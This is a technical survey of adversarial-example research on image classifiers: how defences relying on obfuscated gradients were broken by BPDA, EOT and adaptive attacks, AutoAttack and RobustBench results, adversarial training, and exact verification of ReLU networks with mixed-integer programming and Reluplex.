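A few defences run a long loop on the image before classifying it, for example to search for the nearest "natural-looking" image. Differentiating through the loop is like differentiating through an extremely deep network, because the derivatives of all the steps multiply. The product can be too small or too large for an attacker to use. If each of 100 steps contributes a factor of 0.5, the product is about 10⁻³⁰, and if each contributes 1.5, it is about 4 × 10¹⁷.

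Reparameterisation avoids the loop. The attacker writes the image as x = h(z), where h is a differentiable function whose outputs the loop leaves alone:

g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z

The attacker then searches over z and differentiates f(h(z)), which doesn't contain the loop. In principle, the defence passes the resulting image to the classifier unchanged.

### Thermometer encoding in numbers

Thermometer encoding was based on Goodfellow and colleagues' theory that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. It replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones, in which the ones fill up from the left like the column in a thermometer. With l levels, entry k of the code is 1 if the pixel exceeds k/l and 0 otherwise. With ten levels, the thresholds are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. A pixel of 0.66 exceeds the first six, so its code is 1111110000.

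At an attack size of 0.031, the attacker can move this pixel anywhere between 0.629 and 0.691 without changing its code. A pixel of 0.69 can reach 0.721, which turns on a seventh entry. The code therefore changes in jumps, and its derivative is zero between them.

The designers knew that ordinary gradient attacks would not work on a network with thermometer encoding, so they designed an attack for it, logit-space projected gradient ascent. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.031 in the L-infinity norm, a network with thermometer encoding alone kept 50% accuracy against this attack. When they also trained the network on examples from the attack, it kept 80%. An accuracy of 80% would have been far better than the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured for ordinary adversarial training.

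In the designers' own tests, adversarial examples made on a different, adversarially trained network reduced the defended network's accuracy to 67%. Attacks that used full knowledge of the defended network reduced it less, although they should have been at least as effective.

For BPDA, Athalye and colleagues replaced each entry of the code with the smooth function

min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1)

For 0.66 this gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros. (According to the paper, rounding these values down recovers the code, but that gives ten zeros; rounding up gives 1111110000.) The first six values rise with the pixel at a slope of 1, and the other four have a slope of 0. The estimated gradient for the pixel is therefore the sum of the network's gradients for the first six entries.

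This attack reduced the accuracy of the network with thermometer encoding alone to 1% at ε = 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. It reduced the accuracy of the adversarially trained version to 30%, whereas the designers' attack of the same size had left it at 80%. Adding the encoding had made adversarial training less effective, because the network had been trained only on examples from a weak attack.

### The other defences, and what remained

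Guo and colleagues proposed five ways to transform an image before classifying it: cropping and rescaling, reducing the number of colour levels, JPEG compression, dropping random pixels and filling them in smoothly, and rebuilding the image from patches of clean images. The best kept over 60% accuracy on ImageNet, which they attributed partly to the attacker not knowing the random choices. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to zero by using EOT on the cropping, BPDA on the colour reduction and compression, and both together on the last two.

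A second ImageNet defence resized each image at random to between 299 and 330 pixels across, then placed it at random on a 331-pixel black square, giving 12,528 possible patterns of size and position. The designers tested an attack on a small fixed set of patterns, which reduced accuracy to 32.8%, and dismissed a larger attack as "computationally *impossible*". EOT doesn't need to try every pattern, because it draws new ones at each step. It reduced accuracy to 0%, even when Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image in all ten trials.

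The same technique, with ten random draws per attack step, defeated stochastic activation pruning, which switches off units inside the network at random. Its designers had tested it only against an attack that takes a single gradient step.

The detection statistic, local intrinsic dimensionality, measures how the distances from an image to its nearest neighbours are distributed. The detector's designers had tried an adaptive attack that penalised suspicious values of the statistic, but the attack never succeeded. Its gradient was computed as if the image's nearest neighbours were fixed, but they change as the image is altered. Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector and made examples that the classifier mislabelled with high confidence. The detector accepted 97% of them, compared with 98% of ordinary test images.

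The last two defences use generative models, which learn what natural images look like. PixelDefend slightly changes an image to make it more probable under such a model, then classifies it. Its designers reported 46% accuracy and thought that differentiating through the whole process was impractical. An attack using BPDA, which computes gradients as if the process left the image unchanged, reduced accuracy to 9%.

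Defense-GAN is the one that Athalye and colleagues broke only partly. It has a generator G that turns a list of numbers z into a picture of a digit. To classify an image x, it searches for the z whose picture G(z) is closest to x and classifies that picture instead. Reparameterisation suggests looking for adversarial examples among the generator's own pictures, by minimising

‖G(z) − x‖² + c · loss(G(z))

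This found one for every image, at an average distance about 1.46 times that needed for an undefended network. A perfect search would return such a picture unchanged, and the classifier would get it wrong. Defense-GAN's imperfect search moves the picture slightly, which often undid the attack. BPDA succeeded 45% of the time against the real system. The partial protection Defense-GAN gives therefore comes from the flaw in its search and not from the idea behind it. Because of that flaw, reparameterisation, the third technique, did not itself break any of the nine defences as their designers had built them.

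| Defence | Gradient problem | Dataset | Attack size | Accuracy left | Caveat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031, L-infinity | 0% | 30% with adversarial training |
| Input transformations | Shattered, some also stochastic | ImageNet | 0.005, L2 | 0% | 0.01 by the designers' own measure of distance |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031, L-infinity | 5% | The paper's appendix gives 2% at 0.015 |
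| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0.031, L-infinity | 0% | 9% at 0.015 |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0.031, L-infinity | 0% | |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031, L-infinity | 9% | With adversarial training, no better than adversarial training alone |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 0.005, L2 | 55% | 0% if its search were perfect |
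| Adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 0.031, L-infinity | 47% | Claim stood |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 0.015, L-infinity | 15% | Claim stood, but was much weaker |

The L2 sizes are lengths divided by the number of pixels. On MNIST, 0.005 corresponds to an ordinary length of about 4, which is around where Carlini and Wagner thought people would start to notice the change. This makes the attack's 45% success rate against Defense-GAN less impressive. The rows also cover three datasets of very different difficulty, so the accuracies can't be used to rank the defences.

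### Five warning signs, and a defence that passed them

Athalye and colleagues listed five results that suggest obfuscated gradients:

1. One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones. The iterative attack has probably got stuck.
2. Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones, although the white-box attacker knows strictly more.
3. An attack with no limit on its size still fails on some images. With enough distortion it should always succeed.
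4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss. They suggest trying 100,000 or more points in the ball.
5. A larger attack size doesn't lead to more successes.

Thermometer encoding showed the second sign. The two-input network with c = 1.5 shows the fourth when the gradient attack starts at (0, 0).

The third sign is easy to misread. Tramèr and colleagues examined an ensemble defence based on error-correcting codes that still had nearly 40% accuracy at an L-infinity attack size of 0.5. An attack of that size can turn every image the same flat grey, so no classifier can beat guessing, which gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The defence's designers had taken the same results as evidence against gradient masking, because accuracy fell as attacks grew. But a chain of logarithms and exponentials in the code had made the gradients numerically unstable. Once Tramèr and colleagues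 removed the unstable steps and strengthened the attack, accuracy at an attack size of 0.031 fell from a reported 57% to under 5%.

Signs of gradient masking can appear in models with no defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes ordinary classifiers for voting data that were so confident that their gradients were exactly zero. On another network in the paper, the success of a stronger version of projected gradient descent did not rise steadily as the attack size grew.

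Other researchers soon used the five signs as a checklist, assuming that a defence's robustness was real if it showed none of them. Athalye and colleagues had warned that the signs might not cover every case, and Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found that they miss a defence called parametric noise injection. It adds random noise to a network's weights, in amounts learned during adversarial training. Its designers had reported that it showed none of the five signs.

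Popovic and colleagues trained networks with and without the noise on 100 ImageNet classes, at an L-infinity attack size of 4/255. Under projected gradient descent, the network without noise kept 50.9% accuracy and the one with noise kept 60.6%. When they averaged each gradient over 25 draws of the noise, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.5%, below that of the network without noise. The same reversal occurred for every variant they tried, including those on a second type of network.

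The checklist probably misses this because the noise weakens the gradients without making them useless. One-step attacks left the noisy network at 71.2%, so the iterative attack still did better, as expected. All five signs compare one attack's success with another's, so the results can look normal even when every attack is too weak because none averages over the noise. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding EOT to the tests, but say that even this may not reveal every case. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes measuring how strongly a network masks its gradients, since most existing tests only detect whether it does.

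### Thirteen more defences

By 2020 designers had read the 2018 study and were using its techniques. Tramèr and colleagues tested whether that had solved the problem. They chose thirteen defences accepted at three leading conferences, each illustrating a different idea, and reported on all of them whatever the outcome. They circumvented all thirteen. The designers of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the remaining team hadn't answered the first message.

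The table gives six of the results, all for CIFAR-10 and L-infinity attacks.

| Defence | Attack size | Reported accuracy | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | 8/255 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Diverse ensemble | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
| Error-correcting codes | 0.031 | 57% | under 5% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | 8/255 | about 50% | 32% |
| Mixup inference | 8/255 | about 57% | 43.9% |
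| Asymmetrical adversarial training, generative version | 8/255 | 55% | 37% |

The reasons varied. For the diverse ensemble, a set of networks trained to disagree about the less likely classes, the designers had run their attacks for only ten steps, which was too few. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Increasing the number of steps to 50 cut it to 20%, and 250 steps cut it to 10%. Repeating the attack three times left 7%. A different attack, which starts from a distant misclassified image and moves along the decision boundary towards the original, succeeded on the remaining images.

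ME-Net drops random pixels and reconstructs the image from what remains. Its designers had tested it with BPDA but had not averaged over the random choice of pixels at each step. Averaging over 40 choices cut the accuracy of the adversarially trained version from 50% to 32%.

Tramèr and colleagues expected one defence, asymmetrical adversarial training, to survive their attacks. It trains one detector per class, and its generative version picks the class whose detector gives the highest score. Its designers tested it with an attack that tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes. Raising every detector's score equally achieves this without changing the prediction, so even a perfect optimiser could have failed to fool the defence. Targeting each wrong class in turn fixed the problem.

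The most direct challenge to the 2018 study came from k-winners-take-all, whose designers set out to destroy the gradient. The defence keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can change which outputs are kept and make the scores jump. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the average slope over a wider neighbourhood around the image, using 20,000 random perturbations per attack step, and reduced accuracy to almost zero. As with thermometer encoding, the defence had ruined the adversarial training it was supposed to improve.

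Three defences in the table kept more than 30% accuracy under attack, but this is no evidence for the ideas behind them. The network underneath mixup inference kept 42.5% without the defence. Adversarial training alone kept over 40% on the type of network that ME-Net used, and Tramèr and colleagues found that it also beat the asymmetrical version. They concluded only that nobody had yet used a strong attack to show that the techniques helped, not that the techniques were worthless. They found some support for the intuition behind ME-Net, because the classifier inside it, trained without adversarial examples, kept about 10% accuracy when they attacked it alone.

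Breaking these defences required someone to read each one closely and work out which part mattered, but it did not require a new kind of attack. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

### AutoAttack

A standard test can still catch the more common mistakes. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced one called AutoAttack, which needs no tuning. It combines four attacks and counts the defence as having failed on an image if any of them succeeds.

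Two of the four are versions of projected gradient descent that choose their own step size. They start with steps of 2ε. At set checkpoints they halve the step if fewer than three-quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, and then continue from the best point so far. One version uses the usual training loss. The other uses the difference of logits ratio:

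−(score of the correct class − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

If the correct class scores 5 and the next two score 3 and 1, the ratio is −2/4 = −0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves the ratio unchanged, so inflated scores like those defensive distillation produced have no effect on it. The third attack looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps those that help, so it needs no gradients.

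Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components. Accuracy was lower than the designers had reported for all but one model, where the difference was 0.03 points. It was more than 10 points below the reported figure for thirteen models, and more than 30 points below for eight. One CIFAR-10 model kept 89% accuracy against the version of the attack that uses the usual loss but 0% against the version that uses a ratio-based loss, which is a good reason to run more than one attack. For defences with random components, they also averaged over 20 gradients, and accuracy fell below the reported figure in all nine tests.

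These results are more favourable to the field than those of the 2018 and 2020 studies. For 36 of the 49 models, the reported accuracy was within 10 percentage points of the accuracy measured under AutoAttack. The most robust models used variations of adversarial training.

AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness badly. It left k-winners-take-all with adversarial training at 18.5% accuracy, while an attack that Tramèr and colleagues designed for that defence left it at 0.16%. The two teams may not have tested exactly the same trained network, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test. To allow for this, the public leaderboard RobustBench lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack alongside the best known figure, for more than 120 models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack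 Ensembles* (2022).

### Re-evaluations from 2024 to 2026

The pattern has continued with "Ensemble everything everywhere", a 2024 defence that combines predictions from a network's intermediate layers at several noisy image resolutions. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that the randomness and the way of combining predictions severely masked the gradients. At an L-infinity attack size of 8/255, standard adaptive techniques reduced accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The first version of their report contained wrong results because a bug made the perturbations ten times larger than the defence allowed. Attackers' mistakes are easier to catch than defenders', since anyone with the adversarial images can measure how far they are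 from the originals.

*A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports strong gradient masking in fully differentiable networks, so non-differentiable steps are not the only cause. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, cites work by Kassis and colleagues on defences that clean images with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Earlier tests of those defences had used incorrect gradients.

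Compression defences are a partial exception. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress an image and reconstruct it before classification. One compression model showed classic gradient masking, and adaptive attacks broke it. The two models with the most realistic reconstructions lost only a little accuracy, and attacks using their true gradients were usually the most effective or close to it, as expected without masking. At the larger attack size of 16/255, however, an attack using approximate gradients sometimes did better. Some masking may therefore remain, and a better attack could reduce accuracy further.

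The same fault has appeared in neighbouring fields. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found it in defences meant to stop attackers from reconstructing an image classifier's training data. The designers of these defences had changed the gradients but kept testing with fixed attacks, and simple adaptive changes to the attacks recovered substantially more of the data. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) reports the same pattern in defences for language-model systems.

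*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle in which researchers propose defences and adaptive attacks break them. New defences still work by misleading the attacker's gradient. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) proposes one that does so deliberately, against attackers who see only a model's scores and must estimate the gradient from them. This defence did better than two rivals against two adaptive attacks. Its designers chose and ran those attacks themselves, as the designers of most of the thirteen defences from 2020 had done.

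## Adversarial training, the tested defence that held

The most robust CIFAR-10 defence in the 2018 study came from Mądry and colleagues, who trained a network on adversarial examples, as Goodfellow and colleagues had done in 2014. They made the examples with projected gradient descent, a much stronger attack than a single gradient step. Their defence did not interfere with the attacker's gradient.

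They wrote the goal as one optimisation problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, x is an image with label y, δ is any perturbation within the attack size, and L is the training loss. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the perturbation that raises the loss most, and the defender solves the outer minimum by finding weights that keep the average of these worst-case losses low. Ordinary training is the special case in which δ is always zero. The one-step defence of 2014 also fits this form, since it roughly solves the inner problem by treating the loss as linear. Problems of this form go back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1930s and 1940s.

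If the inner maximum is small enough for an image, no allowed perturbation can fool the network on that image, so a good solution would provide a guarantee. But both halves of the problem are non-convex for a neural network, and no known method reliably finds the best answer to either.

### The training loop

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used an L-infinity attack size of 8 on the usual 0–255 pixel scale, which is about 0.031 when pixels run from 0 to 1. Each update of the weights goes like this:

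1. Take a batch of training images with their labels.
2. Run projected gradient descent on each image, with one random start in the ball and seven steps of size 2, projecting back into the ball after each step.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the perturbed images in place of the originals, and update the weights as in ordinary training.

Training then runs a new attack on the next batch, using the updated weights. Seven steps of 2 can move a pixel by 14, nearly the ball's full width of 16. Restarting the attack several times per image would waste computation, because each image gets a new random start on the next pass through the data.

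Step 3 treats the perturbation as fixed, although the worst perturbation changes whenever the weights do. Danskin's theorem justifies this when δ is the exact maximiser, because a step that lowers the loss at δ then also lowers the worst-case loss. But seven steps may not find the exact maximiser, and the theorem also assumes a continuously differentiable loss, which a ReLU network doesn't have. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged both problems and relied instead on their observation that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

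Madry and colleagues had some reason to think that seven steps of projected gradient descent come close to finding the worst perturbation. Projected gradient descent from 100,000 random starts ended at similar losses, and the peaks it found were about as far apart as random points in the ball. Many different perturbations were therefore almost equally bad, and an attack only had to find one of them. The team conjectured that a network that resists projected gradient descent will resist any attack that uses only gradients.

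The network also has to be big enough. Robust training has to separate the whole balls around images of different classes, rather than just the images themselves, and this takes a more complicated boundary. Some small networks that could learn to classify clean images predicted the same class for every input when trained against the strong attack. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues made the layers of a standard network ten times wider.

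### What it achieved, and how the estimate moved

The CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, a figure Lecuyer and colleagues also give in their comparison with PixelDP. The same design reached 95.2% with ordinary training, so adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about eight points. Accuracy was 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under the seven-step attack used in training, and 45.8% under a 20-step version. It was 64.2% on adversarial examples transferred from a separately trained copy of the network. Accuracy fell further when the attack took more steps and when the attacker knew the weights, as expected when gradients are informative. Mądry and colleagues called the result "still far from satisfactory".

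Athalye and colleagues reduced the defence's accuracy to 47% with attacks of the same size. They believed it did not obfuscate gradients, partly because its designers had already tested for all five warning signs. They cautioned, however, that earlier work had found adversarial training hard to carry out on ImageNet, and that training only on L-infinity examples gives limited protection against perturbations measured in other ways.

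The best evidence about this defence comes from a public contest. In *CIFAR10 challenge* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues released their code, kept a trained network's weights secret, and invited anyone to attack it. They published the weights on 10 December 2017 and started a leaderboard for white-box attacks. Their own 20-step attack reduced the network's accuracy to 47.04%. The 45.8% in their paper presumably comes from another training run. In August 2018 Tianhang Zheng submitted an attack that reduced accuracy to 44.71%, and showed that restarting the 20-step attack ten times reduced it to 45.21%.

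AutoAttack lowered the figure to 44.04% in 2020, and that was still the lowest accuracy RobustBench listed for the network in April 2026. The estimate fell by three percentage points in total, while some other defences that AutoAttack tested lost more than 30 points in one evaluation.

Croce and Hein's results for the individual attacks in AutoAttack are also reassuring. The two versions of projected gradient descent, which use different losses, left accuracy at 44.75% and 44.28%. The attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary also left it at 44.75%. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, was weaker, leaving it at 53.10%. If the gradients were misleading, one would expect these attacks to disagree, and the gradient-free one probably to be the strongest.

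On MNIST, gradient attacks alone slightly overstated the robustness of Mądry and colleagues' digit network. At an attack size of 0.3, both gradient attacks left its accuracy at 90.57%, while Square Attack left it at 88.56%. The four attacks together left 88.50%, about a point below the 89.62% previously reported, so the claim broadly stood. The result weakens the original paper's further claim that the network also resists large L2 perturbations, because the evidence for it came from projected gradient descent, also a gradient attack.

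### Why survival is not a proof

The loss that an attack finds is only a lower bound on the true worst-case loss. Adversarial training minimises that lower bound, and nothing in the procedure limits the gap between the two. As Lecuyer and colleagues point out, the theory requires the best possible attack on every image, and finding it is NP-hard for ReLU networks. The method therefore guarantees nothing about a single prediction or about accuracy under attack. (A variant by Sinha and colleagues does come with a guarantee, but only for smooth networks and only about average loss.)

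Raghunathan and colleagues argued that the gap between the loss an attack finds and the true worst-case loss is worse than a measurement error, because training may widen it. Suppose that with weight setting A the true worst-case loss is 1.0 and the attack finds 0.9. With setting B the true worst-case loss is 3.0, but the loss surface is so hard to search that the attack finds only 0.5. Training that minimises the loss the attack finds will favour B, even though it gives a much less robust network.

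The argument for training on certificates rather than attacks is that minimising an upper bound reverses the incentive. Suppose a proof method can show that the worst-case loss is at most 1.3 for network A and at most 3.4 for network B. Training now favours A. A loose bound makes a network look worse than it is, so the optimiser tends to avoid networks with loose bounds.

Networks trained on one-step examples had behaved just like setting B. An attack that takes seven steps from a random start is harder to mislead, but it could still be misled. The reply to Raghunathan and colleagues is therefore empirical. Years of stronger attacks on Mądry and colleagues' network found only a few more adversarial examples, so the bound used in training seems to have been fairly tight.

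It is a good reply for CIFAR-10, where training for provable robustness has also reduced accuracy. RobustBench lists a small network trained this way that keeps 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, with 32.24% proven. The two figures are close, but both are well below the adversarially trained network's 44.04%, and the small network classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly. On MNIST, however, the most robust network Croce and Hein tested was one trained for certificates. It had 93.96% accuracy under attack and 93.32% proven, ahead of the adversarially trained network on both measures. Loose bounds can steer training away from good networks as well as bad ones, and how much that matters depends on the dataset.

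### ImageNet and adversarial logit pairing

Multi-step training is slow because each weight update takes N + 1 forward and backward passes, where N is the number of attack steps, typically 5 to 20 according to *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019). Training therefore takes roughly 6 to 21 times as much computation as standard training, which was tolerable for CIFAR-10 but not obviously so for more than a million large photographs.

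*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) reported the first attempt to run adversarial training on ImageNet. Training took about six days and used 53 machines, including three spares, with one graphics processor each. The resulting network kept only 3.9% accuracy under targeted white-box attacks of up to 16/255, compared with 0.7% for an undefended network and 1.5% for the best earlier defence.

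It was not quite a test of Mądry and colleagues' objective, however, because Kannan and colleagues trained on a mixture of clean and adversarial images, which they found worked better. Their training attacks also aimed for a particular wrong class instead of just raising the loss, and the attack size was twice that used on CIFAR-10.

They then added a term to the loss. Logits are a network's raw scores, and adversarial logit pairing penalises the difference between the logits for an image and for its adversarial version:

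total loss = adversarial training loss + λ · average of ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖²

where f gives the logits, x′ is the adversarial version of x, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Ordinary adversarial training tells the network only that both images belong to the same class. The extra term also tells it that x′ resembles x more than it resembles other members of that class. Accuracy under attack rose from 3.9% to 27.9%, which would have been an enormous advance. None of the attacks behind that number took more than ten steps.

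Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, ran the same kind of attack for more steps. Raising the number of steps from 20, the default in the released code, to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the model gave the attacker's chosen wrong label 98.6% of the time. When any wrong label counted as a success, accuracy was 0.1%.

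Kannan and colleagues accepted the result for the networks they had released, but said that their published figures came from unreleased ones. Engstrom and colleagues therefore did not test the network behind the 27.9% figure. Still, that figure deserves little weight, because it rests on ten-step attacks on a network nobody else can examine.

Plots of the loss around individual images suggest why the short attacks failed. Pairing sometimes lowered the loss close to the image and made the surface bumpier, so gradient descent took longer to reach the adversarial examples that remained. This looks very like the drift that Raghunathan and colleagues warned about, in which the optimiser finds weights that exploit a training attack too weak for the surface it is shaping. Engstrom and colleagues also blamed the loss on clean images and the targeted training attacks, both of which depart from the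 min-max objective. Their experiments did not separate these causes.

Adversarial training did work on ImageNet at smaller attack sizes. A 2019 network in Croce and Hein's evaluation correctly classified 63.4% of clean images and 27.6% under AutoAttack at 4/255, where any wrong label counted as a successful attack. This is an early result, not the current record, and the attack size is a quarter of what Kannan and colleagues used. RobustBench has since adopted 4/255 as its ImageNet standard and tests on a fixed set of 5,000 images, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*.

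### The CIFAR-10 record

The best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 has risen substantially. These are selected leading results from RobustBench's April 2026 list, all for L-infinity attacks of size 8/255. In WideResNet-34-10, for example, 34 is the depth in layers and 10 is the width relative to a standard network.

| Year | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Additional training images |
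|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | WideResNet-34-10 (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 44.04% | None |
| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.69% | 59.53% | Unlabelled images |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | 91.10% | 65.87% | Extra images |
| 2023 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.27% | 71.07% | 50 million synthetic |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 300 million synthetic |

The 2024 network still held the record in April 2026. In the standard layout, a network of its depth and width has about 366 million weights, compared with about 46 million for the 2017 one. Much of the progress has come with larger networks and far more training data, including images made by generative models. The record network's clean accuracy is now only slightly below the 94.78% of an ordinarily trained network on the same list. But an attacker can still make it misclassify more than a quarter of the test images by changing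 each pixel by at most 8/255.

Adding a defence called MeanSparse to the record network raises its accuracy under AutoAttack to 75.28%. RobustBench ranks the combination second, because projected gradient descent combined with BPDA reduces its accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below that of the network alone. RobustBench also lowers the score for k-winners-take-all from its AutoAttack figure to 7.40%, and notes that Tramèr and colleagues attacked a different network.

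## Exact verification of a finished network

Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network still classifies about 44% of test images correctly under the best attacks, but no number of failed attacks can prove that those images are safe. A program called a complete verifier can check this for a small enough network. Given the trained network, an image, an attack size and enough time, it returns either an adversarial example or a proof that none exists. If it finishes on every test image, the upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy are equal, as they are for a linear classifier.

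### Turning the question into equations

A ReLU network multiplies by fixed weights, adds, and applies ReLUs. The multiplications and additions are linear, and so are the limits that the L-infinity ball puts on each pixel. The condition for a successful attack, that some other class scores at least as high as the correct one, is also linear. Without the ReLUs, the verifier would only have to solve a linear program, which means optimising a linear function under linear constraints, and fast methods exist for that.

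Each ReLU adds a choice between two linear pieces: off, where it outputs 0, and on, where it outputs its input z. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, express the choice with one extra variable, a, which must be 0 or 1. Suppose z always lies between a negative lower bound l and a positive upper bound u. Then the output y equals ReLU(z) exactly when some a satisfies all four of these constraints:

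y ≥ 0

y ≥ z

y ≤ u · a

y ≤ z − l · (1 − a)

With a = 0, the third constraint forces y down to 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. With a = 1, the second and fourth together give y = z, and the first requires z ≥ 0. A linear program with whole-number variables like a is a mixed-integer program. (Letting a take any value between 0 and 1 gives a linear relaxation, which is faster to solve but allows outputs that the real unit never produces.)

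In the two-input network from the start of the report, the inputs to h1 and h2 are x1 + x2 and x1 − x2. At attack size 1 both range from −2 to 2, so both units need a variable, and there are four on/off patterns:

| h1 | h2 | Where it applies | Margin | Lowest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | x1 + x2 ≤ 0, x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | c | c |
| On | Off | x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | c − x1 − x2 | c − 2, at (1, 1) |
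| Off | On | x1 + x2 ≤ 0, x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | c − x1 + x2 | c − 2, at (1, −1) |
| On | On | x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | c − 2x1 | c − 2, wherever x1 = 1 |

Within each pattern the margin is linear, so a linear program finds its lowest value. The four patterns cover the whole square, so the largest possible fall in the margin is exactly 2. With c = 2.5 the margin never drops below 0.5, which proves the network robust at (0, 0). With c = 1.5 it reaches −0.5.

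### Why the cases multiply

Each additional undecided unit doubles the number of patterns, so ten units give 1,024 patterns and 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many patterns are impossible, and a good solver rules out large groups of them at once. A unit needs no variable if its input stays positive, or stays negative, over the whole ball.

The doubling is probably unavoidable in the worst case. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means it belongs to a large family of problems, none of which has a known method that is fast on every instance. A fast method for one of them would give a fast method for all.

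Their proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses, each naming three conditions of which at least one must be true, and the task is to satisfy every clause at once. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can compute a clause:

clause = 1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3)

This gives 0 if all three conditions are false and 1 otherwise. The negation of a condition x is 1 − x. The outputs of n clauses add up to n exactly when all the clauses hold, so deciding whether the network can output n solves the puzzle.

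A network's inputs can be any real numbers, so to keep each input x close to 0 or 1, Katz and colleagues required ReLU(t − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + t) to lie between 0 and t, for some small number t. Sälzer and Lange (2022) pointed out in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that the proof has flaws, including one in this step. The expression is 0 at x = 0.5, so the constraint allows that input. The clauses "x or x or x" and "not x or not x or not x" contradict each other, but at x = 0.5 the network outputs 1 for both. Requiring the expression to equal t would allow only 0 and 1.

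Sälzer and Lange repaired the proof, so the conclusion still holds. They also showed that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. NP-hardness describes the worst case, though, and a particular trained network may be much easier to verify.

### Reluplex

General-purpose mixed-integer programming solvers and SMT solvers can already take on the problem. An SMT solver combines a search over true/false choices with a procedure for arithmetic. Katz and colleagues found both too slow for networks of useful size, because they tended to split on the units one after another. Their own solver, Reluplex, puts off splitting for as long as it can.

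It extends the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex keeps a trial value for every variable. The values always satisfy the equations, but some may lie outside their permitted ranges, and the method repairs those one at a time until all are in range or it can show that no repair is possible. Reluplex gives each ReLU two variables, for its input and its output, and lets them disagree for a while as well. It works like this:

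1. Repair any variable that is out of range, as simplex does.
2. When all are in range, pick a ReLU whose input and output disagree and change one to match the other. This may push other variables out of range again.
3. If the same ReLU has needed five repairs, split the problem into a case where it is on and a case where it is off.
4. Keep tightening the ranges along the way. A ReLU whose input can no longer change sign needs no split.
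5. If a variable's lower bound rises above its upper bound, abandon the case and go back to the split that caused the contradiction, which may be several splits earlier.

Reluplex can check whether the small network's margin can be 0 or less when c = 1.5. It might start at (0, 0), where the margin is 1.5, and raise h1 to 1.5 to bring the margin down to 0. The input to h1 is still 0, which doesn't match h1's new value. Raising that input to 1.5 means moving to (1, 0.5), since x1 can't exceed 1. The input to h2 is now 0.5, so Reluplex raises h2 to match. Both h1 and h2 now match their inputs, and the margin is 1.5 − 1.5 − 0.5 = −0.5, so Reluplex has found an adversarial example without splitting on any ReLU.

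Proving robustness at c = 2.5 requires splitting the problem into three cases instead of four. If h1 is off, the margin is at least 2.5 − 2 = 0.5 whatever h2 does, so only the case with h1 on needs a further split on h2.

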